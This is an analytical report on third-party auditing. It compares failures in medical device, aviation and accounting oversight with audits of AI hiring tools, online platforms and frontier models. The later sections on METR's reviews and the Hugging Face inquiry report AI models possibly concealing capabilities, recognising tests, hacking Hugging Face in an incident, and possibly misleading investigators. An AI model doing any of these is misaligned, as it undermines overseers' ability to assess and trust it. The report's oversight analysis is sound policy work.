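Among notified bodies with experience of issuing new certificates that cover both the quality system and the product, 51% needed 13 to 18 months, 31% needed 19 to 24 months and 10% needed more than two years. That time starts when both sides sign a contract, which in about two-thirds of cases happens within two months of the application. A company that updates its diagnostic software every few months could have a very different product by the time it receives its first certificate.

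Manufacturers cause part of the delay. Only 14 of the 52 notified bodies said that more than half of the files they received were complete. Lack of resources at the notified body made up about 6% of the reasons given for refusals, compared with 30% for applications outside the body's designation and 25% for incomplete files. But a body that is short of staff may take longer instead of refusing, so the low share doesn't show that capacity was adequate.

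Lawmakers postponed the deadlines to avoid shortages of devices:

| Law | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2020 | The device law would apply from May 2021, a year later than planned, because of the pandemic |
| 2022 | More time for diagnostic tests with old certificates |
| 2023 | Devices with old certificates could stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on risk |
| 2024 | Another extension for diagnostic tests, to the end of 2027, 2028 or 2029 |

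The extensions kept useful products available, but they also prolonged approvals granted under the old rules, which had failed to stop PIP. Some of these devices can remain on sale until December 2028 if the manufacturer meets certain conditions. That is more than 18 years after investigators uncovered the fraud, and it delays the full new assessment beyond what lawmakers intended.

Stricter review also had a downside for patients. More than half of device companies in the EU reduced their range of products to cope with the new laws, according to a consultancy's study for the Commission, described by Eglovitch. Some of the abandoned products may have been unsafe or little used, but others may have been good devices that sold too few units to justify the cost of a certificate. Unlike patients harmed by a faulty implant, who can go to court, patients with a rare condition may never find out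 why their surgeon can no longer buy the best device to treat it.

These figures on certificates, refusals and waiting times measure how much reviewing takes place, but not how much safer the new system is. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to know how many dangerous devices the new system stopped that the old one would have passed.

### The EU begins to relax the rules

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to undo parts of the reform. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the Commission argues that repeated extensions were a short-term solution and that some requirements are out of proportion to the risks. It expects the changes to save €3.3 billion a year, according to the European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025).

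| Subject | Rules adopted after PIP | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates | Expire after five years at most | No expiry date; periodic reviews that depend on risk |
| Unannounced audits | At least once every five years | Only if there is a specific reason |
| Routine follow-up audits | Every year | Every two years where there are no safety problems; remote audits possible |
| Files for medium-risk devices | A sample before certification, with more checked later | One representative device before certification; no systematic checks later |
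| Supervision of notified bodies | Full reassessment every five years | Joint national and EU teams check them at least every two years |

The proposal would strengthen public supervision of the notified bodies while reducing what they check at manufacturers. That could be an improvement if most of the old checks found nothing and the joint teams are competent. Requiring a specific reason for suspicion before an unannounced audit is harder to defend in light of PIP. Nobody appears to have given TÜV Rheinland such a reason before 2009, so the rule might not have led to a single surprise visit while PIP was committing the fraud.

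Team-NB's *What is the main safety concern with the revision* warns that the cuts would leave oversight weaker than it was under the old rules. Team-NB's members would lose paid work under the cuts, but consumer groups have similar concerns. In *Consumer Recommendations Revision of the EU Medical Devices Regulations* (2026), BEUC, the European consumer organisation, says it would accept certificates without an expiry date only after a device has passed a second assessment. A first certificate would last five years at most. This would keep one compulsory check after doctors have some experience with the device, then reduce the workload for products with a good record.

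The European Parliament's health committee kept most of the Commission's plan, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The member states must also agree before anything becomes law.

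The plan would put some medical software in a lower risk class. A program that no longer needed a notified body would also stop being high-risk under the AI Act. The Commission had wanted to go further and exempt medical devices from most of the Act, but lawmakers rejected that in May 2026, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing employees approved much of the 737 MAX's design on behalf of the FAA. Two of the aircraft later crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

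The FAA delegated more of the work as the project went on. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the agency at first let Boeing's unit approve 28 of 87 certification plans, which set out how the company would show that each part of the aircraft met the rules. By November 2016, a few months before the FAA certified the aircraft, the unit was responsible for 79 of 91. The unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office overseeing it had a few dozen.

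During flight tests, Boeing changed the MCAS software so that it could move the tail much further than originally planned, but did not send the FAA certification documents describing this. The agency's test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general that they did not. Each group could do its own job reasonably well without noticing that one sensor could now cause a crash.

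The House transport committee's final report, published in September 2020, was harsher. It described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about the test, but the agency did not hear of it. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the employees in this role who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

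Not everyone blamed delegation. An expert committee that advised the transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that the FAA should keep delegating work to company employees, with some improvements. The House report itself described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers. Those managers might still have approved the design if the FAA had made every decision itself.

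Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Apart from giving the FAA a say in who joins a company's unit, the law made several changes:

- Unit members can speak directly to FAA specialists, and managers who put pressure on them can face fines.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilot.
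- The FAA has to check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical design feature.

The last rule is the most useful model for AI because the regulator still reviews the assumptions that everything else depends on. For a tool that ranks CVs, an official could check the provider's claim that recruiters will read past the top five names, while outside reviewers run the routine tests.

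The law reduced the pressure on Boeing's unit but didn't remove its source. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that a new management structure gave Boeing fewer opportunities to retaliate against unit members, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through decisions on pay and temporary layoffs.

The FAA also took back some of Boeing's authority. In 2019 it stopped the company from issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an almost new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. FAA staff had issued the final certificate for that aircraft. Public inspectors checking a finished aircraft can miss a fault behind a wall panel, just as company inspectors can.

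Boeing has since regained part of this role. The FAA renewed the company's general authorisation for three years from June 2025. That September it let Boeing resume issuing final certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with the company and FAA staff alternating weeks. This lets the agency compare results. If Boeing's reviewers find noticeably fewer faults than FAA staff do, they are probably missing some.

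### Company accounts after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts in separate partnerships. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, mainly consulting. The total was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it mattered much more to the Houston office that handled the account.

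When Enron went bankrupt in 2001, American auditors largely supervised themselves. Under a system called peer review, one accounting firm examined another's methods every three years. Deloitte reviewed Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, that year, though the two firms were major competitors. It gave Andersen a clean report, which came out a few weeks after the bankruptcy. Firms that reviewed each other had little reason to be harsh, because a bad report could lead to one in return.

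The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 replaced this system for auditors of listed companies. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can punish them. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least every three years. The law also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Companies still pay their auditors, but the law gave the power to hire and dismiss them to independent board members instead of managers.

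An inspector doesn't redo the audit. The PCAOB picks some of a firm's audits, concentrates on the riskier parts and examines whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The board's staff publish the share of inspected audits that fail this test:

| Year of inspection | Inspected audits without enough evidence |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 34% |
| 2022 | 40% |
| 2023 | 46% |
| 2024 | 39% |

At the four largest US firms, the failure rate in inspections fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024. A failed inspection means that the auditor hadn't done enough to know whether the company's accounts were right. The accounts may still be correct. The rates are also probably higher than the average for all audits, because the board selects many of the audits it inspects for their risk. Even so, after two decades of public inspection, auditors still often signed off without enough evidence, though they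 knew that an inspector might open their files.

The PCAOB's deficiency rates can't show whether inspection helped, because there are no comparable figures from before 2002, so researchers have looked for other comparisons. Some countries refused to let the board inspect local firms that audited companies listed in the US. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors in those countries with auditors elsewhere. Auditors who could be inspected were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

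Neither study is a randomised experiment. Countries that refuse inspections may differ in other ways, and an auditor can issue more warnings out of caution without becoming more accurate. But the two studies use very different methods and both suggest that inspection improved audits, so it probably did to some extent.

Public inspection also reduced the number of auditors. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, counted more than 600 small audit firms that stopped auditing listed companies between 2001 and 2008. These firms tended to be worse than the ones that stayed, and their former clients seem to have received better audits afterwards. The EU lost many notified bodies too, but the remaining ones had to apply much stricter rules to thousands of existing products. Stricter supervision causes less disruption when there are enough good reviewers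 to take over the work.

An audit firm can also cheat on inspections. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly because senior staff had used leaked PCAOB lists of audits due for inspection to improve the files beforehand. Some of the leaks came from a PCAOB employee who hoped for a job at KPMG. A regulator of AI auditors would have to keep its choice of back-checks secret from staff who may well want to work for the firms they check.

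The PCAOB has become politically weaker. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and move its duties to the Securities and Exchange Commission, as part of a budget bill. The Senate dropped the plan after its parliamentarian ruled that it didn't belong in such a bill. The board's chair left in July at the request of the Commission's chairman. The Commission appoints the board's members and approves its budget, so it can reduce inspections without a new law.

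### Why do electrical testing laboratories seem to work?

US workplace safety rules require a recognised private laboratory to approve many electrical products, from power tools to heaters. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a federal agency, recognises about 20 such laboratories. The best known, UL, started in 1894 with support from fire insurers. Manufacturers choose the laboratory and pay for the tests, and several laboratories compete for the same work.

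Garages in New York became more lenient under these conditions. Yet the system has a good reputation, and in 2010 OSHA rejected a European request to let manufacturers of such products declare their own compliance instead.

Standards and repeatable tests are a plausible part of the explanation. A standard for a heater can specify how to block the air inlet, how long to run the heater and how hot the surface may become. A second laboratory can buy the same model and repeat the test for a modest sum. If the casing melts, the first laboratory can't easily attribute the failure to a difference of opinion. The first laboratory also visits the factory without notice to check that the heaters on the production line match the one it tested. TÜV Rheinland never made this kind of check at PIP.

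Hoverboards show what happens when product testers lack a suitable standard. These two-wheeled electric scooters became popular in 2015, and some caught fire because their batteries overheated. Laboratories could test the charger or the battery cells, but no established test covered the complete product. UL published one in early 2016, and that July companies recalled about half a million hoverboards in the US. The laboratories were as skilled and independent in 2015 as they were a year later, but they lacked an agreed definition of a safe hoverboard.

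But other things also keep laboratories strict. Large shops, insurers and local building inspectors often insist on a recognised mark, so manufacturers want a laboratory that these groups trust. When a product starts a fire, investigators can usually identify it from the evidence. UL also serves thousands of manufacturers, so losing one would do it little harm. These influences have existed alongside good standards for a century, which makes their effects hard to separate.

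The evidence that the system works is weaker than its reputation suggests. Fires depend on wiring, smoke alarms and people's habits as well as on product design, so a fall in fires doesn't prove that the laboratories were accurate. A fair evaluation would compare tested products with similar untested ones, but most American workplaces have few untested products.

In 2026 a CV-screening tool is more like a hoverboard in 2015 than a heater, because most of the standards for high-risk AI are unfinished. A rejected applicant also has no physical evidence, such as a burnt socket, to show an investigator. Some narrow AI tests could become as routine as the heater test, such as checking whether a face-recognition system meets a fixed error rate on a secret set of photographs. Standards for frontier models will be harder to keep stable, because a test that is difficult for one model may be trivial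 for its successor a year later.

### Comparing the four industries

| Case | Could someone else repeat the test? | Clients per reviewer | Public supervision at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP | Yes, a laboratory could analyse the gel, but the notified body didn't | Many | Weak, and uneven between countries |
| 737 MAX | Partly; assumptions about pilots needed judgement | One, which was also the employer | A few dozen officials for about 1,500 reviewers |
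| Enron | Partly; an inspector can check records, but estimates need judgement | About 2,300 listed companies | Mostly left to the profession |
| Electrical products | Mostly yes | Thousands at the largest laboratories | OSHA recognises laboratories and audits them |

Measurable requirements help only if reviewers check whether they are met. A simple analysis of the gel could have exposed PIP, but the notified body reviewed procedures instead. Measurement was harder in the other two failures, where the central questions were how quickly a frightened pilot would react and whether Enron's partnerships were really separate companies.

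Having many clients did not protect Andersen. The firm could easily have survived without Enron, but the partners who handled the account had more to lose. The client's value to the person who signs the report is what matters. An AI audit firm with 100 clients could have the same problem if it pays team leaders based on the fees their teams bring in.

Public supervision was weak in all three failures, which fits the view that delegation needs a strong regulator. The comparison doesn't prove this, though, because OSHA is also a small agency with many other duties. Its modest supervision may be enough because buyers, insurers and fire investigators do some of the supervising too.

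Governments seem to consider such differences when they divide up the work. Across nine industries, Stein and colleagues found that public bodies were more involved where information was sensitive, claims were expensive to verify, risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. In aviation, officials help design the checks, collect evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private reviewers collect and judge the evidence, and officials judge only the reviewers. Stein and colleagues did not measure whether dividing the work this way leads to better reviews.

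Famous failures are also a biased sample. People study PIP, the 737 MAX and Enron because they were disasters, while no one investigates the thousands of correct approvals that notified bodies, Boeing's unit and accountants gave in the same years. American air travel became much safer over the decades in which the FAA relied on company employees. Public reviewers make mistakes too, as the missing bolts showed. Suppose private and public reviewers each wrongly approve 1% of products, but private reviewers handle ten times as many. Private reviewers will then be responsible for about ten times as many scandals despite being equally accurate.

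The bias can also make a system look better than it is. PIP's fraud lasted about ten years before the regulator heard of it, and until then anyone could have cited breast implants as a success for delegation. A biased CV tool would be harder to detect than a ruptured implant, so years without a scandal would be weak evidence that AI audits were good. The Gujarat experiment provided a much better measure of how often auditors were wrong, because its back-checkers also measured pollution at plants that nobody had complained about.

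## What have outside reviews of AI systems achieved so far?

Outside reviewers have a track record with three kinds of AI system: hiring tools in New York City, the largest online platforms in the EU, and frontier models. A review is worth doing if it reveals something new and someone acts on it. To relieve an overloaded regulator, it also has to save officials more work than it creates.

### New York's bias audit

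New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor can't have helped develop, sell or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's provider. But the city doesn't accredit auditors, and the employer or provider chooses and pays them.

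The required test is a short calculation. For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median score for the whole sample, then divides each share by the highest group's share to get an impact ratio. The groups are defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. A ratio of 1 means a group did as well as the most successful one. In American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign.

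Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for jobs through a CV tool:

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored above the median | 320 (53%) | 180 (45%) | 0.84 |
| Scored in the top 50 | 40 (6.7%) | 10 (2.5%) | 0.38 |

The auditor would report a ratio of 0.84, which looks acceptable. But if recruiters read only the 50 highest-scoring CVs, a woman's CV is less than two-fifths as likely to be read as a man's. The audit method for tools that produce scores doesn't require the auditor to report this second figure.

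Local Law 144 also sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply. The audit leaves out age and disability. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), written by employees of the auditing company Eticas.ai, identifies problems with the range of groups covered, the reliability of the data and the impact ratio itself.

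Even within this narrow test, the city's rules mostly let the auditor decide how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. The auditor may also leave out data from certain periods if the summary discloses this, so a provider could ask for an audit that excludes months when its tool performed badly.

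### Why so few audits appeared

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so about 5% of the employers had published an audit.

This doesn't show that the other 95% broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use a hiring tool at all, or might use one that the law doesn't cover. The law applies only if the tool plays a predominant role in the decision, as the law firm Fisher Phillips explains. Employers can have a human manager play that role and then treat the law as irrelevant to them. Outsiders can't tell these employers from ones that ignore the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

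The employers' freedom also skews which audits get published. In nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found, the reported impact ratios were above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but an employer can also avoid publishing a bad result by no longer using the tool or by deciding that its recruiters have the final say. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 30 get a ratio below 0.8. If 25 of those 30 don't publish and the other employers do, 70 of the 75 published audits (93%) will show a ratio of at least 0.8, even though only 70% of all the audits did.

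A later search found more audits but a similar gap. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all the public audits they could find by early November 2024 and ended up with 44 reports covering 116 separate audits. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had a public audit. An industry report found that more than 98% of these companies use software to handle job applications. Some of that software only stores CVs, and some of the companies may not recruit in New York, so the true compliance rate must be higher than 2%, but nobody can calculate it from public information.

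### The city's enforcement

The state's chief auditor, Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, examined how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), his staff concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", partly because the city handled complaints poorly and made mistakes when it checked employers.

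The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible violations that the department had missed, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide. Like the students, the auditors couldn't be sure that the law applied without inside information about how an employer uses a tool.

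The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in two years. State auditors made test calls to the city's general helpline, and three-quarters of the calls about hiring tools never reached the right department. A better helpline would also have done little for applicants who never got the required notice.

Either narrow scope or weak enforcement alone would have limited the law. Even if inspectors visited every employer in the city, many could avoid an audit by nominally giving a recruiter the final decision. Employers could also ignore a law that covered every tool that influences hiring, as long as the city missed violations on public websites. Each problem also makes the other worse, because an exemption that depends on what happens inside a company is expensive to check.

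The audits produced impact ratios that applicants and journalists could not have calculated themselves, but there is less evidence that anyone used the ratios to correct a biased tool. Some employers stopped using automated tools even though the city wasn't enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Dropping the tools protects applicants only if the recruiters who take over are less biased than the software.

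Outside auditors tested the tools so the city didn't have to, but the department did not manage the remaining work of finding out who needed an audit and whether they had published one. The Comptroller's office made 13 recommendations, and the city has promised improvements, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an article by DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits.

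### Yearly audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. Each must pay an independent organisation to audit its compliance at least once a year. The rules cover much more than AI, but many concern recommender systems, the software that decides which posts or videos a person sees. For example, these platforms must offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't use a profile of the user.

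The auditor judges each obligation separately and then gives an overall opinion, which can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", according to *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). If the opinion isn't fully positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has a month to explain what it will do, or why it rejects a recommendation. The audit report and the platform's response both go to the regulators, and the public gets a version without confidential information.

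The opinion must offer "reasonable assurance", a term from accounting for a high but not absolute level of confidence. The Commission's audit rules also use accountants' categories of risk, as Hartmann and colleagues describe. Inherent risk is the chance that a platform would break a rule if it had no internal checks. Control risk is the chance that its checks would miss the violation, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor would miss it too. Accountants often multiply the three to get the chance of an undetected violation. If the risks are 50%, 40% and 10%, that chance is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 2%. Accountants can draw on long experience to estimate such figures for a company's stock or unpaid bills, but nobody has comparable experience with a recommender system that may harm teenagers' mental health.

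Large accounting firms do most of the audits. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, Pinterest, Apple's App Store, YouTube and several other Google services in the first round, and KPMG audited TikTok. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes the Act as one of the foundations of a new auditing industry.

The first reports, published in late 2024, typically found that a platform met most of its obligations and fell short on a few. The overall opinion is a poor summary, because one negative conclusion makes it negative. A platform that broke one minor rule could receive the same opinion as a platform that broke ten important ones, so readers have to look at the individual conclusions.

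### How good are the platform audits?

*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) compares four first-round audit reports, including EY's on Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's on TikTok, on rules about recommender systems, advertising based on sensitive data and the profiling of minors. It finds that auditors used inconsistent methods and that their tests of AI lacked technical depth.

To check compliance with the rule about a feed without profiling, an auditor can confirm that the setting exists, read the design documents and interview engineers. An auditor can also create test accounts with different interests, switch profiling off and see whether the accounts still receive different videos. *Beyond the Checkbox* recommends this kind of test, which could expose a setting that doesn't work. Auditors may have done more than the public versions of their reports describe, but outsiders can't check that.

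The choice of sample can also decide the result. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) recommends that auditors draw samples of content and have lawyers assess them, with a method suited to each risk. If one post in 10,000 is illegal, a random sample of 1,000 posts has a 90% chance of containing none. An auditor could then truthfully report finding no illegal posts, but the result would be almost meaningless. Sampling user-reported posts would turn up more illegal content but miss posts that nobody reports, such as those in a closed group whose members all approve of them.

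Regulators can do some checks themselves with few resources. Platforms publish figures about content moderation in several places, including their own reports and an EU database of individual decisions. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) tests whether Instagram's disclosures are consistent with one another and argues that inconsistencies can help detect violations. A mismatch may only reflect different definitions, but officials can ask the platform to explain it.

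The platforms have to answer the auditors' recommendations in public, which is more than New York requires of employers. However, the audits didn't prompt the Commission's main cases. The Commission opened cases against X, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram before the first audit reports came out. Its investigation of X began in December 2023 and led to a €120 million fine in December 2025 for breaches that included misleading account verification and poor access to data for researchers.

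The audits give officials a yearly report on every platform at the platform's expense, and a small team could use it to decide where to look first. But in some first-round reports, auditors gave no conclusion on obligations that the Commission was already investigating. This was understandable because the legal position was disputed, but it left the regulator to do the hardest work without their help.

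### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Illinois's mandatory audits don't start until 2028, so the record on frontier models comes from reviews that developers agreed to. The non-profit tester METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its Claude models.

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that the developer didn't intend. The argument is a chain of claims. For example, Anthropic considers it unlikely that its models are concealing strong abilities and very unlikely that they have severe, unnoticed misalignment. It also expects its safeguards to prevent much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would make good behaviour in tests less reassuring. The report also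 includes an assessment by Claude.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined this argument for METR in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included material withheld from the public, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Even a Level 1 audit on the scale proposed by Brundage and colleagues would usually include some testing of the system.

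The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk in July 2026 was low. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. Some of the withheld examples also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

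The reason METR agreed with Anthropic matters because capabilities change quickly. Safeguards that make one model safe may also work for its successor, but if a model is safe only because it isn't capable enough to do serious damage, the conclusion may be out of date after the next release. An official who read only that METR agreed would miss this distinction.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions in response to its comments. Still, a veto limits what the public can learn from a series of reviews, because readers can't know whether a harsher one would have been published.

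METR had far more access for its next review, in November, which covered the risk that AI takes over research and development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The extra access made the published evidence harder to judge. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared the same day, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from competitors. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that removals had affected the evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much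 of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

In May, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a small staff survey, and METR noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The reviewers wrote that they would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if they had relied on its report alone. They accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

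Anthropic responded to some of this criticism. METR expected the public version of the report to change and published a second review of the planned revisions. METR had done the same in March with a report on the risk of sabotage. A company that has to explain its reasoning to a critical reader may also work more carefully next time, though that effect is hard to measure.

### Is METR independent enough?

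In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. The pseudonymous critic SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't send its supervisor away. SE Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it reviews. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

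METR's reports are some evidence against the charge of leniency. A reviewer that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have called its evidence inadequate or reported that it may have missed its own warning threshold. But METR agreed with the company's main conclusion in all three reviews of the February and August reports. An honest reviewer could have done so as well as a lenient one, and nobody has an independent measurement, like the back-checks in Gujarat, that would show which kind METR is.

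Even a completely independent reviewer would struggle to measure the risk of losing control over AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing" this risk, because there are no settled methods for measuring it and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. Models may also have simply learned in training to pass the tests. Cotra sees a valuable role for outside groups, but wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that many researchers can examine it and develop better standards.

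Nobody with legal power has to act on METR's findings. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. In the EU, a panel of 60 independent experts set up in June 2026 can warn the Commission that a general-purpose model presents a specific risk, which activates the Commission's powers to investigate. METR's criticism could help the panel decide which documents to ask for. METR's reviews may add to public knowledge, but they save officials little work until a public body uses them in this way.

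### Who paid for the Hugging Face inquiry

After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked outside researchers to investigate. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI published a 37-page analysis on 26 August, and that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day.

The investigators had records of about 1,200 AI agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. The work took six days instead of the planned two. To get through the material, they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model and about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided free, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report for METR, called it a "slop-vestigation" because AI did so much of the reading.

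At one minute per message, a person would need almost 1,200 hours to read 70,000 messages, or about nine months at 1,500 working hours a year. The AI made the inquiry possible within a few weeks of the incident, but the computing would have cost about $400,000 at customer prices, which is expensive for a public body. The American testing centre's whole annual budget of $10 million would pay for 25 such inquiries. Supplying the credits probably cost OpenAI less than the customer price. An outside reviewer without free credits would have to pay the full price, which gives companies an advantage when they offer to support an inquiry into themselves.

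The credits created a conflict of interest because OpenAI could have refused to supply more when the work took longer than planned. There is no sign that it did, and it invited the investigators back twice after the first set of data proved too limited. But investigators who need a company's permission for each extra day may hesitate to ask for more time, or may skip a line of inquiry that would use a lot of computing.

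The investigators also used an OpenAI model, a version of which had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had given them false or misleading information. Money from a neutral source, such as the pooled funds some people have proposed, would not solve this if the investigators still had to use the same model. They could use a competitor's model instead, but OpenAI might not want to send confidential records to another AI company, and models from different companies can make similar mistakes.

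Investigators can check an AI reader's work by reading a random sample of the messages themselves. A 1% sample would be 700 messages, which one person could read in about 12 hours. This should reveal frequent mistakes. But if the model had misrepresented only ten important messages, the sample would have less than a 10% chance of including any of them.

The inquiry gave the public a second account of a serious incident, written by people who didn't work for the company responsible. It probably didn't save any regulator much effort, because it was unclear whether the AI Office had the power to investigate.

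## How can weak audits be prevented, and which reviews should stay public?

False passes have several causes, so a regulator needs more than one safeguard. Auditors paid from a common fund can still miss problems if they can't see the training data, and auditors with full access may still pass a system to please the client. But a rule that drives away half of the auditors could do more harm than good if many systems then go unreviewed.

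| Safeguard | Cause of false passes it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator assigns the auditor | Competition for clients | Strong, but only as part of the Gujarat package | Staff to run the assignments; less choice of specialist |
| Pooled fees | Payment by the audited firm | Gujarat package; supply-chain audits point the same way | A levy and someone to manage it |
| Back-checks | Leniency and lack of skill | Gujarat package; tentative evidence that they help alone | About a fifth more review work if 20% of audits get a full repeat |
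| Accreditation | Lack of skill | Mixed | Months of delay; fewer auditors |
| Limits on other business with the client | Payment by the audited firm | Suggestive, from Enron and vehicle testing | Fewer willing firms |
| Guaranteed access | Restricted access | Sound logic, little measurement | Security measures; the developer's staff time |
| Published reports | Leniency and narrow scope, if readers notice | Mixed | Redaction; disputes over wording |
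| Liability for negligence | Leniency and carelessness | Weak | Insurance; auditors may leave the market |

### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

The best evidence favours stopping audited companies from choosing their auditors or paying them directly. The Gujarat reform did this, along with back-checks, and cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. A regulator of CV tools could collect a fee from every provider and assign each tool an auditor at random. If an audit cost €20,000, auditing 200 tools would cost €4 million, and full back-checks of 40 tools would cost another €800,000. Each provider would pay €24,000 plus a share of the administration costs, not much more than it would pay for an audit it arranged itself.

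With random assignment, a provider could no longer pick a specialist. An auditor who is good at testing CV rankings may know little about software that scores video interviews, so the regulator would need a separate list for each speciality. Short lists make random assignment less effective, because a provider that can guess its next auditor can try to win them over in advance.

The lists would be shortest for frontier models, because many of the experts own shares in the developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. A recent employee of the developer could still do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor.

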